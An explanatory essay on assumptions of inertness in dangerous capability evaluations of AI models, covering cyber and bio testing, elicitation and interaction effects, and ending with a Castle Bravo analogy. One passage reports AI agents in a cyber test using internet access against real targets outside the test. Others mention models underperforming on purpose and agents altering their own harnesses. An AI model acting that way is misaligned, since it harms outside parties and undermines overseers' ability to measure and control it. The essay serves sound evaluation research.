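# Hidden assumptions of inertness in dangerous capability evaluations

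## How dangerous capability evaluations work

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and specialist firms also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Each test covers the model with a particular set of tools, instructions and time limits, but after release people will use it under many other conditions. To apply a test's result to those conditions, evaluators have to assume that whatever they left out or held fixed would not have changed the result. This is the assumption of inertness, and it matters most when a test finds no dangerous capability.

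Most systems under test are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons at length before it answers. The model itself only produces text, so it can search the web or run a program only if other software carries out the commands it writes.

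### The components of an AI system

What such a system achieves therefore depends on more than the model. Any part of the system, or of the test around it, that could affect the result is a component, and one particular choice of all the components is a configuration. Ten components come up again and again:

- Weights: the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a given text.
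- Fine-tuning: further training on a smaller set of examples, which alters the weights and can sharpen a particular skill.
- Safety training: fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and that can hide an ability without removing it.
- Prompt: the instructions and information that the model receives for a task.
- Scaffold, or harness: the program around the model that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops.
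- Tools: programs that the model can call, such as a command line or a debugger.
- Retrieval: the fetching of text from the web or a document store, so that the model can use facts it did not learn in training.
- Token budget: the cap on how much text the model may read and write while working on one task, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- Test environment: the machines, files and networks the model works on, usually inside a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour.
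- Human user: the person who sets the task, and who may also supply expertise, correct mistakes or do the physical work.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show the most it can do. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to outside tools, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. None of these requires a new model, but AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

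### From a harm to a decision

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, illustrates every step of the process. The first step is to choose a harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, treats a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm, so the evaluator has to identify the attacker and what currently stops them. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), considers two routes in cybersecurity. A malicious person might use Astra to attack well-defended critical systems, or Astra might cause the damage itself by taking an unauthorised action.

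A developer also has to decide how much capability is too much to release without stronger protections. That level is the capability threshold. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical, and a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and write working code to exploit them, with no human intervention. The other is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means fitted with extra defences. An unknown flaw is a "zero-day", because the maker has had no days in which to fix it.)

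Evaluators cannot test dangerous capabilities on a working hospital or power grid, so they write tasks that stand in for the harm. Some of OpenAI's tasks were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 869 known software flaws, and the model must turn each one into a working attack. Other tasks were more realistic. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into widely used, hardened software, including a web browser and the kernel of an operating system (the system's innermost, most privileged part).

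The next step is to configure the test. For the expert-led tests, OpenAI used its standard Codex harness at the "Ultra" level of reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). Astra received a goal, the target's source code and built versions of it, and common research tools such as debuggers. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. The human user is also part of the configuration, and OpenAI kept that part minimal because the threshold concerns what the model can do alone.

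Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the official release's security measures, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain privileges it should not have had, all within 12 hours.

Scoring is simple when an expert can watch an attack succeed. On benchmarks it involves a choice that can move the result a long way. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators run each task several times and report either the average success rate or the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@*k*. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

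pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and a model that succeeds one time in ten gets there at least once in twelve attempts about 72% of the time. Irregular, a security-testing firm that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, gave both kinds of figure for a set of long attack scenarios: Astra solved nine of ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. An attacker who can retry unnoticed should care about the nine. One who gets a single try should care about the 59%.

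Refusals also complicate scoring. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct, a generous assumption, raised the score to 90%. Whether Astra scored above or below the baseline therefore depended on how evaluators accounted for its safety training.

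Comparing the results with the threshold takes some judgment, since "many hardened real-world critical systems" doesn't specify a number. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The outside evidence was strong but more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on its tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts had allowed it, but the targets also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much web access mattered.

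The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, including more training to refuse attacks on computer systems and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can intervene. OpenAI had announced beforehand that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", so the finding is as much about the configuration as about the model.

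AISI later tested Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe performance in public use. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure what someone who got around them could do with a model, though it would be a poor measure of what an ordinary subscriber can do today.

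### A decision made in doubt: GPT-5.4 Thinking

Astra's result was positive, so it depends little on the assumption of inertness. If a model has broken into a hardened kernel in one configuration, it can do so in at least that configuration, however the others behave. An earlier OpenAI decision was harder. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity but wrote that it could not be certain the model had the capabilities in question.

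High is the lower of the two thresholds. A model reaches it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, a score that a model with High capability ought to reach. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached all three canary thresholds. It passed 11 of the 15 attack scenarios in the cyber range, which uses emulated networks.

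The configurations differed a good deal from test to test, and from those OpenAI later used for Astra:

| Test | Model | What the model had to work with | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | GPT-5.4 Thinking | A Linux machine with common attack tools | At least one success in 12 attempts, from 16 runs |
| CVE-Bench | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Remote access to a web application, without its source code or a description of the flaw | Success on a single attempt, over 3 runs |
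| Cyber range | GPT-5.4 Thinking | An emulated network | At least one success in 16 trials |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, with no internet | A working attack through the intended flaw, within a token cap |
| Expert-led tests | GPT-6 Astra | Source code, research tools, the web and up to 64 subagents | A working attack on real software, which experts checked |

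OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the three canary tests. Capture-the-flag problems follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range had neither active defenders nor the clutter of a network in everyday use. A model could therefore do well on all three and still fall short of High. The tests were meant to rule the capability out, because a model that failed one of them would lack a necessary skill. But that inference holds only if the model failed because it lacked the skill, and would still have failed with a better scaffold or a longer run. OpenAI did not have to rely on this inference here, since the model passed.

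OpenAI did have to rely on a similar assumption elsewhere in the same document. It called all of its capability results a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. It also concluded that it could rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. One test behind that conclusion used 20 real problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for more than a day, and no model in the comparison scored above 8.33%. With a gap that wide, the conclusion may well have been right, but it follows from a lower bound only if we also assume that no configuration within reach would have closed the gap. OpenAI had stopped using the test by the time of the Astra card, after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

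### Why evaluators leave things out

Evaluators cannot test every configuration because there are too many. If each of the ten components had only three settings, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, configurations, and running them one after another at 12 hours each would take about 80 years. Most components have far more than three settings, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited.

To learn whether Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator also wants to change only the model, so the scaffold and the budget stay the same. This is good experimental practice, but a scaffold that suited last year's model may hold back this year's. Improving the set-up, however, makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. When OpenAI updated the scoring and machinery of one of its exploit benchmarks for Astra, scores rose slightly for reasons unrelated to the model.

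Outside evaluators are more limited, since they can test only what the developer lets them use, usually for a short time and with little technical information. The developer may or may not give them a version of the model without safety training, often called "helpful-only". OpenAI gave one to SecureBio, a nonprofit that assessed Astra's biological capabilities. Including human users is expensive because evaluators have to recruit them. The human uplift evaluations in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, for example, measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search.

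Since the summer of 2026, evaluators have also had a pressing safety reason to leave internet access out of their tests. As OpenAI described it, AISI had given agents internet access in a cyber test so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. Restricting access makes tests less realistic, and some security experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) argue that sealing models off makes their true capabilities harder to judge.

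### False negatives and false alarms

Leaving things out of an evaluation can produce a false negative, where a capability is judged absent although some reachable configuration has it, or a false alarm, where a capability is judged present although it is absent or too weak to matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on published flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. A model that relies on remembered flaws may do worse against new software.

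A false negative usually does more harm than a false alarm. After a false negative, the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs, and may learn of the mistake from an attack. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities, describe the spread of such risks as irreversible. After a false alarm, the developer adds safeguards the model does not need, and legitimate users face refusals and delays. That harm is not trivial in cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attack and defence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it argued that broad access also has safety benefits, because it lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

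A little decision theory shows what the difference in cost implies. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the cost of missing it, and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when *p*, the probability that the model has the capability, exceeds 1%. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.4 Thinking is consistent with this rule, because it applied the safeguards when it could not rule the capability out. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and an evaluator who tests a weak configuration and assumes its failure shows that the model lacks the capability will set *p* too low.

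## What it means to assume that a component is inert

Suppose an evaluator tests a model without a debugger, finds that it rarely breaks into the target, and concludes that it is safe to release. That conclusion depends on what the debugger would have done. Write *C*(*s*) for the success rate of configuration *s*, and *s* + *k* for the same configuration with component *k* added. The effect of the component is then

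*C*(*s* + *k*) − *C*(*s*).

It is tempting to call the debugger inert if this effect is small, but a release decision doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Let *τ* be the capability threshold, treated here as a success rate, although developers usually write their thresholds in words. If *τ* is 50%, a debugger that raises the success rate from 5% to 30% leaves the decision alone, while one that raises it from 48% to 51% reverses it. The effect may also differ from one configuration to another. So the definition has to be:

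*A component is inert for a decision if adding it to any configuration that a relevant actor could reach never carries* C *past the threshold.*

In symbols, there are no reachable configurations *s* and *s* + *k* for which *C*(*s*) < *τ* ≤ *C*(*s* + *k*). "Adding" here includes changing or removing a component, such as by raising a token budget or removing safety training.

This definition is demanding, but a weaker one would not let evaluators rule out every combination of the components they left out. Suppose the tested configuration scores below the threshold, and the evaluator left out a debugger, web search and a better scaffold, all of them inert. With the debugger added, the success rate stays below the threshold. This new configuration is also reachable, so adding web search to it can't raise the rate above the threshold either, and the same is true of then adding the scaffold. No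 combination of the three is therefore dangerous. If "inert" meant only that a component made no difference to the configuration under test, the evaluator could rule out danger from adding each component alone, but not from adding several together.

OpenAI called its capability results for GPT-5.4 Thinking a lower bound, but a decision to release a model needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Evaluators infer an upper bound from a lower bound by assuming that whatever they left out is inert.

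### Inert for which decision, for whom and until when

The same component can be inert for one decision and active for another. If web search raises a model's success rate from 20% to 35%, it is inert when the threshold is 50% and active when the threshold is 30%. A developer with two thresholds, like OpenAI's High and Critical, may therefore need a separate argument about the same tool for each threshold.

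Whether a component is inert also depends on whom the developer is worried about. Someone using a chatbot on a website can change little except the prompt. A programmer who pays for direct access can build a scaffold, and someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning could therefore be inert when the developer is deciding whether to offer a model through a website, but far from inert when it is deciding whether to publish the weights.

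The set of reachable configurations also grows with time, because people invent better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research points out that this could make a model with published weights much more dangerous than it was at release, and that no developer's test team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community. It suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. That works if the model is still on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result, but if the weights are published, the assumption has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

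### Three forms of the assumption

The assumption is easiest to spot when a component is missing from the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a clear case from a neighbouring field. Some safety tests describe a situation to a bare language model and ask what it would do, and readers then draw conclusions about agents, which are models that act through a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the unstated premise "scaffold-generalization" and regard its truth as an open empirical question. They are concerned with propensities (what a system tends to do) rather than capabilities, but the inference has the same structure.

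A component can also be present but held at a default value. Every scaffold has rules for handling malformed commands and for choosing what to discard when its memory fills up. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain how much these rules can affect results. One scaffold may repair or retry a command that another rejects, and a model may fail a long task only because the scaffold discarded an observation it needed later. An evaluator who writes "tested with tools" has usually tested only one way of connecting the model to the tools.

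Defaults are easy to overlook because evaluators often don't report them, and readers can't question settings they don't know about. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on or off. The rate may be higher for the safety tests that developers run, since the audit covered academic papers.

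With safety training, the assumption is instead that the component can only lower capability. An evaluator who tests a helpful-only model and treats the result as a ceiling for the released one assumes that restoring the safety training cannot raise *C* past the threshold. That is usually plausible, since refusing does not help a model complete a dangerous task. The assumption could still fail if the released model also received later training that the helpful-only copy did not. Testing only the released model is riskier, because training that an attacker can undo or bypass may have lowered its score. Such training may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on the biology test, where it declined many of the questions.

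### Components that matter only together

The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts a set of intrusion tasks, the threshold is 30%, and the evaluator has left out an extra tool and a longer token budget.

| | Standard budget | Longer budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra tool | 10% | 11% |
| With the extra tool | 12% | 40% |

An evaluator who tests one change at a time finds that the tool adds two points and the longer budget adds one, and calls both inert. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would score 13%. It scores 40%, and the difference is the interaction between the two components:

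40 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 27 percentage points.

This could happen if the tool were a debugger that the model needed a long time to use well. On the standard budget, the model would run out of tokens before the debugger helped, and on the longer budget without the debugger, it would only spend more time guessing. By the definition, neither component is inert, because adding the tool to the longer-budget configuration raises the success rate from 11% to 40%. The evaluator ran the other three configurations but not the dangerous one, which combines the tool with the longer budget.

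With two components, the remedy is one more run. With ten components that each have two settings, changing one at a time takes 11 runs, including the baseline, and testing every combination takes 1,024. Fractional factorial experiments are a compromise that varies several components at once but runs only some of the combinations.

Small effects can also accumulate without any interaction of this kind. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine settings that each retain 90% of a system's capability, which together leave 0.9^9, or about 39%. Correcting any one of them would raise that to only 43%, so each would look unimportant on its own, although correcting all nine would restore 100%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real settings are not independent and can compensate for one another. For instance, a longer budget might make up for a missing tool, in which case correcting both would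 add less than the sum of their separate effects.

There is good evidence that components interact in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model. They also measured how far each pairing departed from what its parts would predict:

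residual = result for the pairing − average for the model − average for the harness + overall average.

A residual of zero means that the model and the harness contribute separately. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the share of runs that ended normally with a scorable answer, right or wrong. The residuals changed sign between benchmarks, so a pairing that did better than expected on one kind of task could do worse than expected on another. The tasks were ordinary, such as repairing software and handling service requests, and the study didn't measure how large the interactions would be for dangerous capabilities. Still, the results make it hard to defend choosing a scaffold on the grounds that it worked well with another model.

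### How it differs from related problems

The assumption of inertness is closely related to the elicitation gap, the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. But inertness is a claim about whether the decision would change, which the size of the gap alone doesn't determine. A gap of 30 points doesn't change the decision if the best reachable configuration is still well short of the threshold, while a gap of three points can be enough to cross it.

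Wrongly assuming that a component is inert produces a false negative. Benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training, usually inflates the score and so typically causes a false alarm instead. Both errors can occur in the same test and partly cancel out, which would make the score look right despite them. A model might also underperform on purpose, and then the result could be too low even if the evaluator had left nothing out.

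### Human attackers and unexpected inputs

Attackers assemble some dangerous configurations deliberately, but others could arise from what a model happens to encounter in use. Redwood Research distinguishes two corresponding kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get a model to do by modifying it or interacting with it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if deployment inputs trigger dangerous behaviour that the test inputs did not.

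To bound what human adversaries could do, the developer hires a red team to imitate them. If the deployment is fixed, the developer can judge whether the red team is good enough mainly by comparing its labour and skill with the adversaries'. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and outclass. The contractors could not match the entire open-source community, but Redwood Research argues that they can still stay ahead of the terrorists, because both can read what the community publishes. This is reasonable as long as the red team keeps working, since a team that finished in March has not tried a scaffold published in June. The red team's results also apply only to the adversaries it was chosen to represent, so these contractors would not bound what a state intelligence service with more than 100 people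 could do.

Bounding the effect of deployment inputs is harder because the component that varies is the input itself, not the skill of a person whom evaluators could outperform. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe it, a questionnaire states the relevant facts in a short paragraph. A deployed agent has to piece them together from emails, chat messages and files. Dangerous capability evaluations are often more realistic than questionnaires, but no sandbox contains everything an agent will come across in a year at a large company.

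Evaluators therefore try to show that if the model had the skill, it would have shown it in the test. They can prompt a helpful-only model, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Redwood Research worries that both methods may fail for mundane reasons. For example, training on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks given to both AI agents and human experts, the agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the humans. Training such an agent to imitate the experts might make it worse at the task, and the evaluator would then underestimate its capability.

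### Whether a capability belongs to the model or the system

Astra's weights cannot break into a hardened browser by themselves, though it is natural to say that Astra can. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of a capability already relies on some theory of what a capability is. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer such a theory in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*.

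They identify the model with its weights and architecture. They treat the prompt, the scaffold and even the procedure for choosing each next word as "background conditions", like the lighting in a room where an expert looks for forged vases. Poor light may prevent the expert from spotting a forgery, but it doesn't take away the expertise. Likewise, a model's failure in one set of conditions doesn't show that it lacks the capability.

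This suggests a simple definition, that a model can do something if it does so reliably in *some* background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this is how most practitioners understand capability, but they reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will give the right sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. So they require conditions in which the model reliably succeeds *if its output is best explained as directed at the task*. Their shorthand is that the model would succeed if it "tried", although they don't insist that a model can literally try.

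They also propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, but the model that was told to say 57 will still say 57 and fail the test. If the word "plus" replaces the plus sign in the original problem, the model that is adding will still answer 57.

The word "some" in this definition makes a capability much easier to establish than to rule out, because a single successful configuration is enough to establish it, while ruling it out means excluding every configuration. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise describes the absence of a capability as particularly hard to ensure, since what a system does depends on how skilfully its user instructs it. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has evaluators try several sets of background conditions,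 so a finding of inability still depends on assuming that the untried ones are inert.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines capability by average performance over a range of prompts, which must stay clearly above a baseline. That makes sense for ordinary use of a product, but it is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker looks for a prompt that works and then keeps using it.

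Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary they draw around the model is largely a convention. They suggest that if evaluators hold some feature of the scaffolding fixed across all evaluations, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. This is awkward for safety, because a default that no evaluator ever varies would become part of "the model". Nobody would notice that evaluators had assumed it was inert, and an attacker could change it as easily as before.

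Zhu and colleagues have a more practical answer: evaluators should declare which components are under evaluation and whether they fixed or varied the rest. Scores of 62 and 58 compare two models if both ran in the same scaffold, but they compare two complete systems if each model had a scaffold built for it. The declaration may go out of date during a run, because some agents can now alter their own harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that evaluators then need to record both the starting harness and how it changed.

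Fine-tuning shows most clearly why the boundary can't settle a safety decision. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model. On that view, a developer could truthfully announce that its model cannot do something, even though anyone with the weights could train a version that can. They allow, however, that if a little training is enough, the original model probably had the ability already. Similarly, they hold that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability, but the system made up of the model and the filter lacks it. In both cases, the release decision depends on whether a relevant actor can get access to the fine-tuned or unfiltered version.

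### A model that needs a manual

A model might fail to reprogram an industrial controller but succeed nine times out of ten when someone pastes the controller's manual into its prompt. Is that model capable of reprogramming the controller?

For Harding and Sharadin, the manual is part of the prompt and so a background condition, which suggests that the answer is yes. But they recognize that with enough help in the prompt, a model could succeed at almost anything by repeating what it was given. They call such conditions "gerrymandered" and exclude them because they think copying explains the output better than an attempt at the task does.

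Whether that exclusion applies here depends on the manual. If it contains one finished program and the model copies it out, the output will stay the same when the user asks for a different program, and the model fails the test. If the manual only lists the controller's commands, the model has to write the program itself, so its output will change with the request and the model passes.

But suppose the manual contains a finished program for every request anyone is likely to make. The model then only has to find the right page and copy it. Its output changes when the request changes and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the test. Harding and Sharadin concede that a purely behavioural test cannot distinguish between two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. To tell looking up from programming, an evaluator would need a request that the manual doesn't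 cover. Harding and Sharadin would also say that the model has a more limited, "deployment-specific" ability, like a person who has memorised every vase in one auction house and can detect forgeries only there.

An evaluator could report several success rates instead of arguing over a yes or no. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines separate rates for a model that receives no help, one that receives the correct prerequisites for a task, and one that receives corrupted prerequisites. The model with the controller would score low without the manual and high with it. Planting errors in the manual would show whether the model notices them or follows them.

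For a dangerous capability evaluation, it then matters who can get the manual and what they could do with it alone. If it is on the open web and the model can search, anyone can retrieve it. If the manufacturer keeps it secret, most attackers will never see it, but a disgruntled employee might. If any technician could follow the manual, the model adds little to the danger, but if understanding it takes years of training, the model may have made that training unnecessary. Harding and Sharadin leave the abilities of a model's users for another paper, but they note that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malware that the model could not create alone.

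## The Castle Bravo test and lithium-7

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away.

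The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers expected one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel to react and assumed the other, lithium-7, was inert, but both reacted. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). In *Castle Bravo* (2013), a government history of the test, Kunkle and Ristvet trace most of the fallout to a different assumption. We need to know which component the planners wrongly left out before we can draw any conclusion about AI from the case.

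### How lithium adds to the yield

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The first full-scale American device, Ivy Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons in 1952. Its fuel was liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The device and its refrigeration equipment filled a three-storey building, so no aircraft could carry it. Bravo was the first American test of a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium.

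Deuterium fuses much more readily with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, than with itself. Tritium is costly to make, and half of it decays every 12 years or so, so the designers relied on the lithium to produce it during the explosion. Lithium has two stable forms, or isotopes, and a neutron can turn either of them into helium and tritium:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + 4.8 MeV

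lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

(An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit used for the energies of single nuclei.) The lithium-6 reaction releases energy, while the lithium-7 reaction consumes it. About 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. Natural lithium contains less than 8% lithium-6, and enriching it is expensive.

On its own, the lithium-7 reaction would only take energy out of the fuel. But the tritium it makes can then fuse with deuterium:

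tritium + deuterium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV

The lithium-7 reaction absorbs 2.5 MeV and the fusion that follows releases 17.6 MeV, for a net gain of 15.1 MeV. The net gain with lithium-6 is higher, at 22.4 MeV, but lithium-7 leaves more neutrons. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, and fusion only replaces it. Lithium-7 re-emits the neutron with less energy, and fusion then adds another, so one neutron becomes two. The extra neutron can make more tritium from lithium-6, or it can release roughly 200 MeV by splitting a nucleus in the uranium around the fuel. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, attributes 10 of the bomb's 15 megatons to fission.

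Whether lithium-7 is inert depends on the speed of the neutrons. Below about 3 MeV, only lithium-6 produces tritium. Bates and Chadwick show that at 14 MeV, the energy of the neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion, lithium-7 is about ten times as likely as lithium-6 to produce tritium. Physicists recognised the lithium-7 reaction only once they had good sources of neutrons above 5 MeV. An experimenter with slower neutrons could have tested lithium-7 carefully and correctly found that it made no tritium, but the result would not have shown how lithium-7 behaves in a hydrogen bomb.

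### What the designers overlooked

Historians and participants disagree about whether the designers didn't know of the reaction, hadn't measured its rate, or knew of it and left it out.

Harold Agnew, who later became director of Los Alamos, thought they didn't know. He had been project engineer for Romeo, the next device in the Castle series, and Richard Rhodes interviewed him in 1994 for *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's transcript, *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*, Agnew recalls that a Los Alamos group had measured lithium using photographic emulsions. The technique could not detect low-energy reactions, so the group "missed it entirely". Agnew was there, but he was speaking forty years later and was unsure whether Bravo had yielded ten megatons or fifteen. He also seems to describe a different reaction, in which lithium-7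 absorbs one neutron, releases two, and becomes lithium-6.

The published physics suggests that the designers had reason to suspect the reaction but lacked a good measurement of it. According to Bates and Chadwick, physicists knew enough by 1954 about how excited lithium-7 decays that they should have expected tritium. The first report of it that Bates and Chadwick could find, by a Los Alamos physicist named Frye, appeared on the day of the test. Frye estimated a cross section (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to react) of 50 millibarns for 14 MeV neutrons, but only for one of the ways the reaction can happen. In July, his colleague Thomas estimated 325 millibarns, close to the modern figure of 302. Thomas relied mainly on existing measurements, so Los Alamos could probably have made a similar estimate before the test if someone had thought it worth doing.

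Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb* gives a third account, in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Wellerstein's article. Arnold writes that the designers considered only the lithium-6, then realised their error and sent a warning that reached the test staff too late. Wellerstein called this account curious and doubted that the designers had simply ignored lithium-7, because they already planned to test a bomb with unenriched lithium. That plan is a good reason to think they hadn't forgotten about lithium-7, but they could still have assumed that it would contribute little. Wellerstein himself writes in *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014) that they assumed only one isotope would react. The reader who raised the question suggested that the designers saw a reaction that consumes energy and judged it negligible. No document on either side settles the matter.

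All three accounts assume that lithium-7 caused the extra yield. When Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos codes, they found that lithium-7 had not contributed very significantly. They asked Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs hydrogen bombs, for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick agree that the early calculations treated lithium-7 very crudely, but they suspect that the large error came from elsewhere, perhaps from the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. They present this as speculation and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

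Two laboratories' calculations are better evidence than a recollection, and Los Alamos has no obvious motive for abandoning a simple explanation without offering another. But Bates and Chadwick don't publish a figure for lithium-7's share of the yield. The detailed papers appeared in a classified Los Alamos journal, so most physicists can't check them. Spivey (2026) lists their titles, such as "An Investigation of the Bravo Surprise", in *An academic approach*. If the new calculations are right, the designers were roughly correct to discount lithium-7, at least for Bravo, though they had poor grounds for doing so.

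### The other Castle shots

Los Alamos and Livermore exploded five more devices that spring. Their results offer a partial check on the lithium-7 explanation, because the proportion of lithium-7 varied widely from device to device. The yields below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a US military agency. The predictions come from the February 1954 schedule, except the one for Yankee. Planners substituted a different device for that test after Bravo and predicted 9.5 megatons.

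| Shot | Lithium-6 in the lithium | Predicted yield (megatons) | Actual yield (megatons) | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 40% | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 7.5% (natural) | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
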